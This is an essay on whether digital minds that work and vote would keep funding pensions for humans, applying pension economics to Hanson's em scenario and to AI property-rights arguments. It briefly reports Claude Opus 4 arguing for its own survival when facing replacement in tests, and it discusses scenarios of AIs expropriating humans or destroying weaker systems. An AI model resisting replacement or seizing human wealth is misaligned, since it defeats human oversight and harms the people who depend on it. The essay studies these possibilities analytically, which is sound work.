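# Would digital minds keep paying pensions to humans? What holds up old-age transfers when the payers will never be old humans

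## Why workers pay for the old, and the case of humans among digital minds

A government funds a pay-as-you-go pension from the taxes of current workers, instead of from savings the pensioners built up. The average pension equals the tax rate times the average wage times the number of workers per pensioner. With three workers for every pensioner, a 15 percent tax on wages gives each pensioner 45 percent of the average wage. If workers stopped paying, the pensions would stop too once any government reserve ran out. *The political economy of social security* (Galasso and Profeta, 2002), a survey of research on why such schemes exist, reports that all developed countries have a public pension system and that the overwhelming majority of these are pay-as-you-go. In 1995 they absorbed 4.5 percent of GDP in the United States, 13 percent in Italy, 16.5 percent in France and over 20 percent in Sweden.

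Some writers expect that minds running on computers will eventually do nearly all the work, and that humans will live much as pensioners do now. Whether those minds would keep paying humans depends on why workers pay for the old today, which economists have long found hard to explain.

Retirees are a minority of voters. They made up around 20 percent of the voting population in the United States and 25 to 35 percent in continental Europe when Bohn (2009) described the problem this poses for pensions in *A Static Model for Voting on Social Security*. If voters choose the tax rate afresh in every period and consider only their own income in that period, a retiree, who pays no payroll tax, wants the rate that raises the most revenue. A higher rate would discourage so much work that revenue would fall. A worker pays the tax and gets nothing back in that period, and so wants a rate of zero. Under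 majority rule, the median voter, the one in the middle of the range of preferences, decides the outcome. Where workers outnumber retirees, that voter is a worker, so the tax is zero and there is no pension.

Voters behave differently. In a poll of 2,000 Americans that the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, ran with the polling firm YouGov, 77 percent opposed cutting benefits for current and future retirees, although 30 percent believed that the programme would no longer exist when they retired. The same share, 77 percent, opposed paying $1,300 a year more in payroll tax, so they support the scheme as it stands but not paying much more for it. Any explanation in which workers carefully weigh taxes against benefits has to account for the fact that nearly half did not know that their payroll taxes fund the benefits of current retirees.

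Most explanations of why workers pay for the old fall into five groups. Workers expect to grow old, so a vote for the pension is partly a vote for their own. Many have ageing parents, and the pension covers part of the cost of looking after them. Some feel indebted to the old, who worked and paid for the previous generation's pensions. Older people are an organized lobby and tend to vote with pensions and health care in mind, while the young divide their attention among many issues. Finally, statutes, courts and in some countries constitutions make a promised pension harder to cut than a majority might like.

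*The expectation of growing old* has the most economic research behind it. *The Political Economy of Social Security Reform* gives an idea of its strength in the United States, where 40 percent of voters lose from the public pension over their whole lives, but fewer than 10 percent lose counting only future taxes and benefits. Galasso and Profeta list other motives, such as that the scheme gives low earners back more than they put in, or that it can pay a better return than saving when population growth exceeds the interest rate. Workers get these benefits only through a pension they later draw, so these motives depend on the same expectation.

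### Eight billion humans and eight trillion payers

Suppose the same pension exists in an economy where humans no longer earn wages and digital minds work, pay taxes and vote. Digital minds are minds that run on computers, whether developers built them as AI systems or copied them from particular human brains, in which case they are called uploads. The recipients are biological humans, a closed group, meaning one that the payers can never join, however long they run. A thirty-year-old electrician, by contrast, will be a pensioner in about thirty-five years.

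If there were 8 billion humans, roughly the present population, and 8 trillion digital minds, there would be 1,000 payers for each human. The cost of each pension would be spread over a thousand payers instead of a few, but humans would cast just under 0.1 percent of the votes, about a two-hundredth of the share that American retirees had in Bohn's figures. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. With 100 or 10,000 payers per human, humans would still be too few to decide any election that was not close to a tie.

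There are few published estimates of how many digital minds there will be. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people with backgrounds in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Respondents were asked how long after the creation of the first digital mind the combined "welfare capacity" of all digital minds would match that of a given number of humans. The median answer was five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. Welfare capacity is the capacity to be better or worse off in a way that matters morally. A single mind with a thousand times a human's capacity would therefore count as a thousand humans, so the answers don't give the number of minds. Some respondents expected a much longer wait. Among those who thought the trillion mark would be reached at all, the mean was almost 500 years.

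Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, but the median respondent gave digital minds of any kind only a 40 percent chance of arriving by then. They also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Eight trillion is eight times the largest population they asked about. On this evidence, the figure is high but not absurd.

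The assumption that digital minds vote is probably the more demanding of the two. Respondents in the same survey expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the first decade. If only humans could vote, there would be no puzzle, because the recipients of the pensions would set the tax. The case in which digital minds vote is still worth working through because it lets us consider what they would do with the political standing that human workers have now.

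### Hanson's retirees

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a future of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em," short for emulation, is his word for an upload. In his scenario billions of ems, perhaps trillions, crowd into a few dense cities. Most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, and competition among them lowers wages until most can barely afford to exist. Humans cannot compete with them. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said that all humans would quickly have to retire but that collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. In his scenario they are rich because they owned everything from which the new economy grew.

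Hanson uses an analogy with retirement to explain why trillions of hard-pressed workers would leave a rich and idle minority alone. He argues that people today do not kill retirees and take what they own because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order on which everyone else relies, and because working people have many direct social ties to retirees. Ems might hold back for the same reasons if they share those institutions with humans, or have closely interconnected ones, and keep their ties to ordinary humans. On these grounds he calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the new world.

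Hanson also sees where the analogy is weakest. Humans all expect to retire, he writes, while "ems don't expect to become human". He replies that retired ems would be vulnerable in ways similar to humans, so the question becomes whether digital minds would have an old age of their own to protect. The concession matters more for pensions than his brief treatment suggests, because economists have relied most heavily on the reason he gives up to explain why workers vote for pensions at all. It is an open question how much of the security of today's retirees comes from that reason and how much from the two he keeps.

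Hanson is inclined to think the two are enough and that people overrate kindness. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he described putting the analogy to an audience of about seventy retired people. They took to it readily, but many still held that only empathy stops the rest of society from robbing retirees. He thought they were missing the economic reasons for respecting property.

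In an online forum debate over whether humans could live on their investments in an economy run by AI, one participant gave a less hopeful account of the same facts. The participant, who also used the figures of 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AIs, argued that the young spare the old for three reasons: they want to retire themselves one day, they care about their own parents, and they would find it hard to coordinate against the power the old have accumulated. The participant thought that only the third reason might apply to AIs, and that minds much smarter than humans would soon solve the coordination problem. The other side answered that any group of AIs that took humans' wealth would be teaching others to do the same to it.

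The two accounts differ about affection, and much of the difference comes from the kind of mind each describes. Hanson's ems are copies of people, so they remember human lives, and some would remember living relatives. The forum participant was thinking of AIs that are indifferent to humans and have no family ties to them. An argument from social ties may therefore hold for an electorate of uploads but fail for one of AI systems that never had a human parent.

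The pessimist's case is stronger for pensions than for property because cutting pensions requires less coordination. Seizing a minority's wealth takes a conspiracy or an army, and each participant runs a risk if the others back out, whereas a pension can be lowered by a vote, with the election providing the coordination. A commenter under Hanson's post added that robots would have a clear characteristic distinguishing their own large group from everyone else, which has no real counterpart in present societies. Workers who turned against the old today would be turning against members of their own families and an age group they will eventually join.

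The speed of ems is a further problem for the analogy. Bryan Caplan, also an economist, quoted the retiree passage in full in his review of the book for Econlib (2016) and objected that ems run so fast that millennia pass for them in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. That figure fits about a hundred generations a year, since 0.995 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.6. But the calculation gives every generation the same risk, and an arrangement that has already lasted fifty generations may well be safer than a new one. Caplan did not expect expropriation, because he thought that anyone making ems would pick docile people to copy. In a later exchange on Econlib, Hanson did not challenge the arithmetic. He said that he had offered a reasonable hope, which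 is "quite different from 'don't worry'", and that he could give few guarantees.

Hanson doubts that one vote per em would work when some ems run far faster than others, and suggests that weighting votes by speed might. If all 8 trillion digital minds ran at a thousand times human speed, which he takes to be typical of ems, this weighting would reduce the human share of votes from about a thousandth to about a millionth.

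### Pensions and property

Hanson's humans live on investments rather than a pension. In the introduction to The Age of Em they enjoy "a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments", and in the MIT interview he advised people to make sure they have assets or insurance to cover their needs. Such income is a funded claim because it comes from assets already owned or set aside, whereas a pay-as-you-go pension is a claim on taxes not yet paid.

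A legislature can end a pension by setting a tax rate to zero, and in Bohn's model voters are free to do so in every period. Ending an income from shares or land requires someone to take the shares or land, against rules that also protect every other owner. Hanson's point about the stability of the legal and financial order is therefore a good argument that property is secure, but a much weaker one that pensions are, because a majority can cut a pension by ordinary vote without breaking any rule. Taxes could also wipe out a funded claim without any formal seizure, though, and the forum participant expected AIs to vote for taxes on land and other property so high that humans could not survive.

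Even if human property were safe and humans were rich as a group, many of them might own nothing. People who had never held shares in the new economy would get no income from shares, and once wages were gone they could not start saving. Their only income would be transfers from digital minds or richer humans, so pensions would still matter.

Each of the five supports depends on something that a payer who can never join the recipients may lack. The expectation of growing old works only if payers will one day draw the pension, and in a closed group none will. Family feeling works only if payers have relatives among the recipients, and a sense of debt only if they see the past work of humans as done for their benefit. A lobby has force only over politicians who stand to lose votes or money by crossing it, and here those politicians answer to an electorate that is 99.9 percent digital. The law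 depends less on payers' feelings than the other supports do, but it still works only if payers obey courts and cannot easily rewrite the rules.

A support that passes the test may still be unable to sustain a pension by itself. Today all five usually operate together, and Bohn suspected that public pensions are popular for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes. To get around this, he built a model without altruism, income differences or any hope of a future pension, and asked whether family ties alone could win a majority for the tax.

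## Voters who expect to grow old

Most other economists start with the hope of a future pension, which Bohn left out. They assume that voters care only about themselves, and ask whether this hope is enough to make them pay for current pensions.

### What a worker gets back

At a fixed tax rate, a pay-as-you-go pension grows with the number of workers and their wages. Suppose each member of one generation pays 20 in tax, and the next generation is 10 percent larger and earns 20 percent more per head. Each pensioner then receives 20 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 26.4, a return of 32 percent over a generation, which is close to the sum of the two growth rates. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1958 that such a scheme can last while paying a return equal to the growth rate.

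If growth exceeds the return on saving, the scheme gives everyone, including the young, more than saving would. Galasso and Profeta find this explanation unappealing on both empirical and theoretical grounds, and report that economists have largely disregarded it. *The Political Economy of Social Security Reform* points out that growth is generally lower than the return on capital in practice. A selfish 20-year-old would therefore usually prefer to save the money rather than pay the tax.

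An economy of digital minds could grow very fast, because developers could copy a working mind. If the number of payers doubled while the number of humans stayed the same, a fixed tax rate would double each human's pension. But a payer who never draws a pension loses the whole contribution, however fast the economy grows.

### Taxes already paid

In 1975 the economist Edgar Browning offered a reason why a majority might support a pension that is a poor deal over a whole life. Voters don't get back the taxes they have already paid, whatever the result of the vote. A voter who thinks only of money therefore compares future taxes with the future pension. As workers get older, they have fewer taxes left to pay but expect the same pension.

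An example without interest or growth shows how much difference this makes. Everyone earns 100 a year from age 20 to 65, pays 20 of it in tax, and draws a pension of 45 a year from 65 until death at 85. If there are the same number of people at every age, there are 2.25 workers for each pensioner and the taxes exactly cover the pensions. Over a lifetime each person pays 900 and gets 900 back. The last column of the table shows a digital payer that pays the same tax for the same 45 years and never draws the pension.

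| Age | Taxes still to pay | Pension still to draw | Human voter's gain if the scheme continues | Digital payer's gain if the scheme continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 900 | 900 | 0 | −900 |
| 45 | 400 | 900 | +500 | −400 |
| 52.5 | 250 | 900 | +650 | −250 |
| 65 | 0 | 900 | +900 | 0 |

The median voter in this population is 52.5 years old and would lose 650, or six and a half years' wages, if the scheme ended. Until retirement, a human's gain from keeping the scheme equals the taxes that person has already paid, so it rises by 20 with each year of work. A digital payer can't recover its past taxes either, but it has no pension to set against the taxes it has yet to pay. Each further year costs it 20, and its remaining loss shrinks only because it has fewer years left to pay. A digital mind that expected to work forever would expect to pay forever. If it discounted the future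 at 3 percent a year, ending the scheme would be worth 667 to it, more than six and a half years' wages.

A positive interest rate makes the scheme worse for the young but doesn't change the result of the vote. At 3 percent, a 20-year-old would lose about three years' wages over a lifetime by staying in. But voters older than about 42 gain, and they make up two thirds of the electorate in this population. The median voter still earns a return of more than 8 percent a year on their remaining taxes.

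With a thousand payers for each human, a pension of 45 would cost each payer only 0.045 out of a wage of 100. A voter might not bother to oppose such a small tax, but under Browning's argument that voter would still have no reason to support it.

Voters can expect to gain from a pension scheme without being certain that it will pay them. In the example, a 45-year-old who has 400 left to pay and may receive 900 gains on average if the chance of being paid is above 44 percent. The break-even chance is 28 percent at age 52.5, 78 percent at 30 and 100 percent at 20. American voters are far from certain of being paid. In a 2017 survey by the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, 18 percent thought that Social Security would definitely be able to pay them benefits, 29 percent thought that it probably would, 40 percent said maybe and 13 percent said definitely not. A middle-aged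 voter who answered "maybe" could still have a good financial reason to defend the scheme. A digital payer has no chance of drawing a human pension, so it would not have this reason at any age.

### How good the deal is for American voters

Browning's argument works only if the median voter does better from the pension than from other investments. Galasso (2002), in *Social Security*, tested this for American presidential elections from 1964 to 1996. He took a married couple of the median age among people who reported voting, which was between 43 and 46, and gave them the median family income, with the husband earning 70 percent of the couple's wages. He counted only the payroll taxes from the election until retirement and the pensions after it, and calculated the rate of return that made the two equal in value.

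For the couple voting in 1964, the pension returned 9.8 percent a year. The same money invested in the Standard & Poor's index until retirement would have earned 0.7 percent a year, and government bonds would have lost 3.8 percent. The pension's advantage then shrank. In 1972 the pension and shares both returned 6.7 percent, and by 1976 shares returned 9.4 percent and the pension 6.3 percent. Galasso attributes the decline to higher payroll taxes and a younger median voter. The median voter's age fell from 46 in 1968 to 44 in 1972, after 18-year-olds got the vote, which added two years of taxes to the calculation.

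For later elections he had to rely on official projections. They gave a return of 5.7 percent in 1984 and 7.0 percent in 1996, while shares returned an average of 5.6 percent from 1964 to 1996. The pension estimates may be too high because they assume that the tax rate stays at its 1996 level and that no government cuts benefits substantially. But the method leaves out the value of a pension as insurance against living unusually long.

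Whether the pension is a good investment depends heavily on what voters could earn elsewhere. According to Galasso, Bohn calculated in 1999 that the American scheme beats a safe asset paying 3.7 percent but would lose majority support if voters could earn 6 percent on other investments. In a later update, Bohn found that the scheme should keep its majority under a variety of assumptions.

These figures show that the typical American voter had a financial interest in the pension, but not that voters acted on it. The interest was much smaller for some voters. A single man on a middle income could expect a return of only 3.2 percent in 1984, and Galasso did not examine whether such men supported the scheme less. Across countries, the studies that Galasso and Profeta reviewed find larger pension systems where the median voter is older, as Browning's argument predicts.

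The Hoover survey fits less well with pure self-interest. In it, 58 percent opposed slower growth in benefits for current retirees, but only 48 percent opposed it for future retirees. Most voters are not yet retired, so one would expect the reverse if they cared only about their own pensions. Retired respondents may account for part of the gap, and some workers may think that cutting today's pensions would make their own less safe.

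The size of the pension in these models also depends on voters getting closer to receiving it. Galasso (1999), in *The U.S. Social Security System*, built a model of the American economy in which each election sets the payroll tax, then added the projected ageing of the population. The number of workers per retiree fell from 5.45 to 4.72, which made the pension a worse investment. But the median voter's age also rose from 44 to 46, leaving that voter fewer years of tax to pay. The second effect was stronger, and the winning tax rate rose from 11.2 to 13.3 percent. Galasso had adjusted the model to produce the actual rate of 11.2 percent, so matching that rate is no evidence for the model. The rise, however, follows from the assumption that voters get closer to a pension as they age. Digital voters get no closer to a human pension with time, so ageing among them would not raise the tax they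 chose.

### Why the next generation pays

Browning assumed that voters choose the scheme once and for all. In practice they can change it at every election, which brings back the problem in Bohn's simplest case, because voting for this year's tax does not guarantee next year's pension. Galasso uses the same point to explain why, if the return is so good, the median voter does not demand a larger scheme. Voters can raise only the current tax and cannot control what later voters do.

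Economists therefore had to explain why voting to pay pensions today would make future payment more likely. Galasso and Profeta trace the usual answer to Peter Hammond, who described an implicit contract between generations in 1975, and to later work that placed this contract in repeated elections. Under the contract, workers pay the old because they expect the next generation to support them if they pay and to refuse if they don't.

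Boldrin and Rustichini (1995), in *Equilibria with Social Security*, reduce this to a game in which the generations move one after another. Each has a single choice, which is whether to pay the generation before it. Suppose that a worker who pays gives up 20 and that there are 1.5 workers for each pensioner, so that a pensioner receives 30. Leaving interest aside, there are four possible results for a worker:

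| | The next generation pays | The next generation does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker pays | +10 | −20 |
| The worker does not pay | +30 | 0 |

A worker would most like to pay nothing and still draw a pension. To rule this out, suppose that every generation follows the rule "pay if all earlier generations paid, and otherwise do not". If all earlier generations paid, a worker gains 10 by paying and gets 0 by refusing, because the next generation would then refuse too, so the worker pays. If somebody has already defaulted, the next generation will not pay whatever the worker does. The worker would then lose 20 by paying and get 0 by refusing, so the worker refuses. Nobody can gain by departing from the rule, so self-interest alone is enough to keep the pension going.

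The threat has to be severe to work. Boldrin and Rustichini also consider a more forgiving rule, under which each generation looks only at whether the one immediately before it paid. If that generation defaulted, current workers are supposed to refuse payment, which leaves them with 0, but if they pay, they will get pensions and end up with 10. They would rather pay, so nobody carries out the punishment, and a generation that foresees this can default safely. Under the stricter rule, a single default ends the pension for good.

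In this game, the cheated pensioners cannot punish the workers who defaulted, because they are a minority and cannot win a vote. The next generation of workers does it instead, by refusing to pay the defaulters. Since retirees are politically weak in the human version too, the political weakness of humans in a digital electorate is not what breaks the arrangement.

The arrangement fails when a digital worker compares paying with refusing. Paying for human pensions loses it 20, and refusing loses it nothing. The table shrinks to a single column, because no later generation owes the worker a human pension. Even the strictest rule therefore cannot punish refusal by withholding one. If paying humans has no effect on anything else that digital minds want, every digital voter does better with a tax of zero, whatever it believes about later voters.

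With a closed group of recipients, the theory allows only a pension of zero, which is a more definite prediction than it makes for humans. Among human workers, such a contract can sustain many different tax rates. No pension at all is also possible, since a worker who expects nothing from the next generation has no reason to pay. Galasso and Profeta report that critics have attacked the theory for predicting so little. Economists have had to add assumptions about which outcome voters would choose. Some assume that the first generation shares the gains with its successors, and others that it takes everything and leaves later voters just willing to continue.

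A different punishment could restore the arrangement if later digital voters denied those who had cut off humans something else, such as support in their own old age. This rule would be harder to maintain than the human one, because digital minds could keep the same contract among themselves and leave humans out, saving every generation of payers the tax. Human workers cannot do the same, because they would be leaving out their own future selves.

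### Paying until the change comes

The same reasoning applies to human workers in the years before digital minds take over the payments. Boldrin and Rustichini prove that if some future generation is certain not to pay, no earlier generation will pay either. The generation just before the default knows it would pay and receive nothing, so it refuses. The generation before that foresees this and refuses too, and so on back to the present. If human workers knew when selfish digital voters would start setting the tax, and expected those voters to stop the pensions, the scheme could collapse long before then.

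Uncertainty about the date weakens this conclusion. Boldrin and Rustichini extend their model to a population that grows at an unpredictable rate. They find that voters may keep a pension even though everyone knows that it will eventually end and that some generation will pay without being repaid, because each generation thinks it likely enough that the collapse will come later. In the worked example, a 30-year-old who puts the chance of drawing the pension below 78 percent loses on average by paying, while a 52-year-old with the same doubts still gains. This suggests that the youngest voters would withdraw their support first, followed by progressively older ones, and that the scheme would keep its majority until middle-aged voters had serious doubts.

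The economists Thomas Cooley and Jorge Soares studied how easily the contract can fail. *A Positive Theory of Social Security Based on Reputation* (1999) models an economy whose voters adopt a pay-as-you-go pension and keep it. *Will social security survive the baby boom?* (1996) applies the same kind of mechanism to the American population, whose growth has varied a good deal. In their model, people live for four periods, working in the first three and retired in the last. The first voters choose a rule that links benefits to the relative sizes of the generations, and later voters can only keep the rule or abolish it. If a majority abolishes it, everyone stops trusting that pensions will be paid in future.

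In this model, the pension collapses at the rate of population growth the United States has had since the Second World War. The threat of losing their own pensions keeps workers supporting the scheme only while those pensions are worth more than the tax. The scheme survives if workers must pay what they owe current retirees before abolishing it, because abolition then costs them their own pensions without saving them the tax.

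Digital voters under the same obligation would behave differently. Like human workers, they would have to pay the humans who had already retired. But they would lose no pensions of their own by closing the scheme to everyone who had not yet retired. The obligation would therefore protect current retirees, while the pensions of the next generation of humans would depend on how the digital minds voted.

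### A pension that raises the return on capital

Boldrin and Rustichini (2000), in *Political Equilibria with Social Security*, add a motive for supporting pensions that does not depend on a good return from the pension itself. A tax on workers reduces their saving, which makes capital scarcer and raises the return on it. Workers who have savings may therefore gain from the tax. One worker saving less would not change the return, but a majority that votes for a tax makes everybody save less at once, much as a cartel raises its price by having all its members cut output. Boldrin and Rustichini call this the monopoly power of the median voter.

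This motive deserves separate attention because the payer does not have to grow old in the same way as the recipient. It requires only that the payer owns savings. Galasso and Profeta set out the gains and losses for a young worker when the tax rate rises slightly:

−w + w(1 + n)/(1 + r) + [a × (dr/dk) + (dP/dw) × (dw/dk)] × (dk/dτ)/(1 + r)

Here w is the wage, n is population growth, r is the return on capital, a is the worker's savings, k is capital per head, P is the pension and τ is the tax rate. The worker favours a higher tax if the total is positive. The first term is the tax paid now. The second is the worker's own future pension, discounted to the present. In the square brackets, the first part is the higher return on the worker's savings. The second is a reduction in the pension, because less capital means lower wages and so less tax collected on them.

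For a payer who will never draw the pension, the second term disappears and so does the second part of the bracket. What remains is the tax on one side and the higher return on savings on the other:

−w + a × (dr/dk) × (dk/dτ)/(1 + r)

Whether this can be positive depends on the amounts involved. Suppose a worker earns 100, spends 60 and saves 40. A tax of 20 leaves 80, and if the worker divides it in the same proportions, 48 is spent and 32 saved. If everyone does this, capital falls by a fifth. In a textbook economy, where a third of output goes to the owners of capital and capital wears out within a generation, savers would get back about 16 percent more for each unit saved. The worker's 32 would then be worth as much later as 37 saved at the old return, which is less than the 40 saved without the tax. The tax therefore lowers the worker's spending both now and later.

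The worker would break even only if the amount paid back on each unit of savings rose by about 75 percent instead of 16 percent, assuming logarithmic utility, a common textbook choice that fits the constant proportions. A fall of a fifth in capital could raise it that much only if labour were a very poor substitute for capital. In most cases the payer's own pension has to make up the difference, and a digital payer does not have one. Galasso and Profeta add that nobody had yet tested how much the effect matters in practice. The effect also depends on a closed economy, because if savers could invest abroad, a tax in one country would do little to change their return.

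Even where the higher return covered the tax, it would give digital voters no reason to choose humans as the recipients. The return rises because money moves from those who would have saved part of it to those who spend it. It would rise just as much if the money went to any other group that spent it, including other digital minds, or to a government that spent it on public buildings. Digital savers could also get the higher return without giving anything away, by taxing saving directly and handing the revenue back to themselves.

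The distribution of wealth weakens the motive further. Galasso and Profeta explain that a fall in capital benefits those who own assets and harms those who live on wages. In Hanson's scenario, most digital minds can save little, while humans own much of the capital. The tax would lower the digital majority's wages and raise the return on investments that belong largely to humans, so digital workers would have a reason to vote against it even if someone else paid it.

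## Whether digital minds would have a retirement of their own

A payer who will never be human might still expect to become useless one day, as Hanson's ems do. That would give it a reason to want a pension scheme, but humans would benefit only if the digital minds let them in.

Digital minds could stop working for several reasons. Uploads may wear out, better systems may replace older AI systems, and some minds may prefer leisure.

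### Uploads that wear out

Hanson expects uploads, which are copies of brains, to lose flexibility as they adapt to particular environments, just as brains do. Engineers could do little about this, because in his scenario they can copy a brain but make only limited tweaks to how it is organized. After a few subjective centuries (centuries as the upload experiences them), an upload can no longer compete with younger ones. In his interview with MIT IDE, he gave a shorter useful career of perhaps one subjective century.

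A retired upload need not die, because the cost of running it is roughly proportional to its speed, so it can slow down and live on very little. At the thousand times human speed that is typical in Robin Hanson's scenario, a career of one subjective century takes about 37 calendar days. The upload could then run at human speed for a thousandth of the cost.

At that price, an upload could pay for its own retirement. If it saved an amount equal to 1 percent of its running costs throughout its career, it could afford a full year of retirement at human speed, even without interest. Hanson thinks the whole era of ems may last only a year or two. The low wages he expects are within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which may well leave room to save the 1 percent.

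Workers who can save for old age this easily don't need later workers to support them. They need their savings to be safe from seizure, so they have a reason to defend property rights but not the taxes that fund pensions. Retirement among uploads therefore helps humans who own assets much more than humans who live on a pension.

Many uploads might have no old age. Hanson expects most of them to be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. He thinks uploads would see the end of a spur as forgetting part of their own lives, not as a death. A spur with a vote might therefore use it in the interest of the longer-lived upload it came from. If it voted only in its own interest, it would be facing a few hours of tax and often no pension.

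### AI systems that better ones replace

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about AI systems that were never human. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property so that they come to depend on the legal order that also protects human owners. Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked him in episode 48 (February 2026) why systems that do all the work would expect to end up like humans who do none.

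Assadi described an economy with three kinds of AI systems, A, B and C, ordered from the weakest workers to the best. Humans are weaker than all of them and no longer work. If the AI systems took everything humans owned, the A systems would realize that they could be next. Filan objected that the workers could draw an obvious line between those who do something useful and those who do nothing, which would leave the A systems safe. Assadi replied that the A systems will probably stop being useful one day too, while still holding the property they have built up. They will then be in the same position as the humans.

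Assadi was writing about the seizure of property, but his example also works for a vote on pensions. Suppose A systems make up 40 percent of payers and expect to work for another 5 years, B systems 35 percent and another 15 years, and C systems 25 percent and another 40 years. At a tax of 20 a year, an A system has 100 left to pay, a B system 300 and a C system 800. If all later draw the same pension, the A systems have the most to gain from it. The median voter is a B system, so the scheme survives if the pension is worth more than 300 to a B system.

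The electorate might not stay so mixed. Developers have reason to copy their best system, so C systems could soon outnumber the others, and the median voter would then have the most years of contributions ahead. Filan described an extreme case in which systems that nothing will ever surpass make up 60 percent of the workforce. Assadi replied that the other 40 percent might refuse to work for the same wages once they saw what had happened to humans. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker ones might wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models would remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs. In an election, though, the 60 percent could end the pension without destroying anyone, and a strike by the other 40 percent would be the only protection left.

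The argument also requires progress to continue after humans have left the workforce. Filan found that plausible but could imagine designers eventually getting everything possible out of each atom. Assadi replied that demand could still change. If children wanted a new kind of bracelet, the systems best at making the old kind would lose their work. He also assumes that many kinds of AI arrive gradually, because a single system that overtook everything else within days would have no rivals or successors to worry about. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement, which could produce such a system, at 5 to 10 percent, although he calls the data extremely noisy.

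### Leisure and upgrades

In the same conversation Assadi suggested that AI systems might want to work for a while and then enjoy their wealth. Filan answered that anyone building an AI to do a job would prefer one that didn't want to retire. Assadi agreed, other things being equal, but thought the prospect of retirement might make a system work harder, as it does for start-up founders who plan to get rich in ten years and then sail round the world. Assadi said he had no idea whether AI systems would want to retire and did not want his argument to depend on their wanting to. He was also wary of comparing them to human retirees, because people have norms about the old that are specific to humans.

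Even if AI systems wanted leisure, it would do little for pensions. The founder pays for the yacht with his own money and, like Hanson's upload, wants his savings to be safe. Competition would also probably select against the taste for leisure among uploads. Hanson describes a world that quickly eliminates less productive workers, where most uploads are workaholics who may work 12 hours in each subjective day.

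The possibility of upgrades weakens the argument more than a love of work does. If developers can keep improving an existing system, it need never become obsolete and has no reason to fear joining the humans in retirement. Assadi anticipated this and asked why humans could not keep receiving upgrades too. Filan thought AI systems would be easier to change, because their developers can record the training data, examine every artificial neuron and design a system from the start to accept later improvements. Evolution did not design the human brain for updates. Assadi asked whether a digital copy of a human would have the same advantages. Filan agreed that it would share many of them, but said that nobody would have designed the original brain. He called his argument very speculative, since developers have so far mostly made AI systems bigger and more confusing.

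If Assadi is right, upgraded humans could earn a wage and would not need a pension. Those who refused the upgrade would still need support, and voters who had accepted it might feel little sympathy for them. If Filan is right, AI systems would stay useful while humans did not, and most of the electorate would have nothing in common with the pensioners. Hanson assumes that nobody can usefully reorganize a copied brain, which would make uploads more like humans in this respect and the digital minds most likely to face a real old age.

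### What retired models have been promised

Developers already retire AI models when better ones arrive. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 3 model in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, retirement at Anthropic normally means that the public can no longer use the model.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of retired models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The promise covers every model that Anthropic releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but it does not promise to act on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*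 that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

Opus 3 received more than this. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users could still talk to the model. It also said it would publish weekly essays by Opus 3 for at least three months, because the model had asked for somewhere to share its thoughts. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every future model. It said it can't keep all its models running because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it serves.

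These commitments fall far short of a pension. Stored weights do nothing until someone runs them, so the basic promise to store them keeps a retirement possible but does not fund it. A retired model has no income, and the commitments give it no way to enforce them. Anthropic pays the costs itself, so no later generation of models has supported an earlier one or learned to expect support in return. Anthropic says it is exploring giving past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests", and this idea is the closest thing to a pension.

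The company's reasons also bear on Filan's point about what builders want. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it behaved in worrying ways when the test left it no other option. Anthropic is responding partly by making retirement less alarming and partly by training models to view it more positively. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer Claude models object to retirement much less than older ones. The essay is unfinished and written on behalf of a group that opposes these retirements. Starlight suspects that the change reflects damage to the models rather than contentment. Whatever the cause, if training can remove a model's objection to retirement, a future developer could produce voters who expect to become obsolete, don't mind, and so have no reason to insure themselves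 against it.

### One scheme or two

Suppose digital minds do want a pension scheme. Retired ones need not die, so each generation would join all the earlier ones in retirement. If every generation were the same size, after ten careers there would be ten retired generations for each working one, and a fixed tax would pay each retiree a tenth of what the first retirees initially received. If each generation were twice as large as the last, retirees would never outnumber workers.

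The table uses the same human pension of 45 as before, which costs each of the 1,000 payers 0.045, and adds one retired digital mind for each payer. A payer earns 100 a year and costs 50 a year to run at working speed, so it earns twice its running cost, which is within Hanson's factor of four. A separate scheme covers only retired digital minds, and a pooled scheme also covers humans.

| Speed in retirement, compared with working speed | Tax per payer, separate scheme | Tax per payer, pooled scheme | Share of the pooled tax saved by leaving humans out |
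| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth | 5 | 5.045 | 0.9% |
| A thousandth | 0.05 | 0.095 | 47% |
| A hundred-thousandth, close to paused | 0.0005 | 0.0455 | 99% |

Payers save the same 0.045 in every row, but that is a much larger share of total pension spending where digital retirement costs less. In the middle row, which matches an upload slowing from a thousand times human speed to human speed, a human costs 900 times as much as a retired mind. Humans are 0.1 percent of the recipients but receive nearly half of the money, so anyone who wanted to cut the tax would consider cutting their pensions first.

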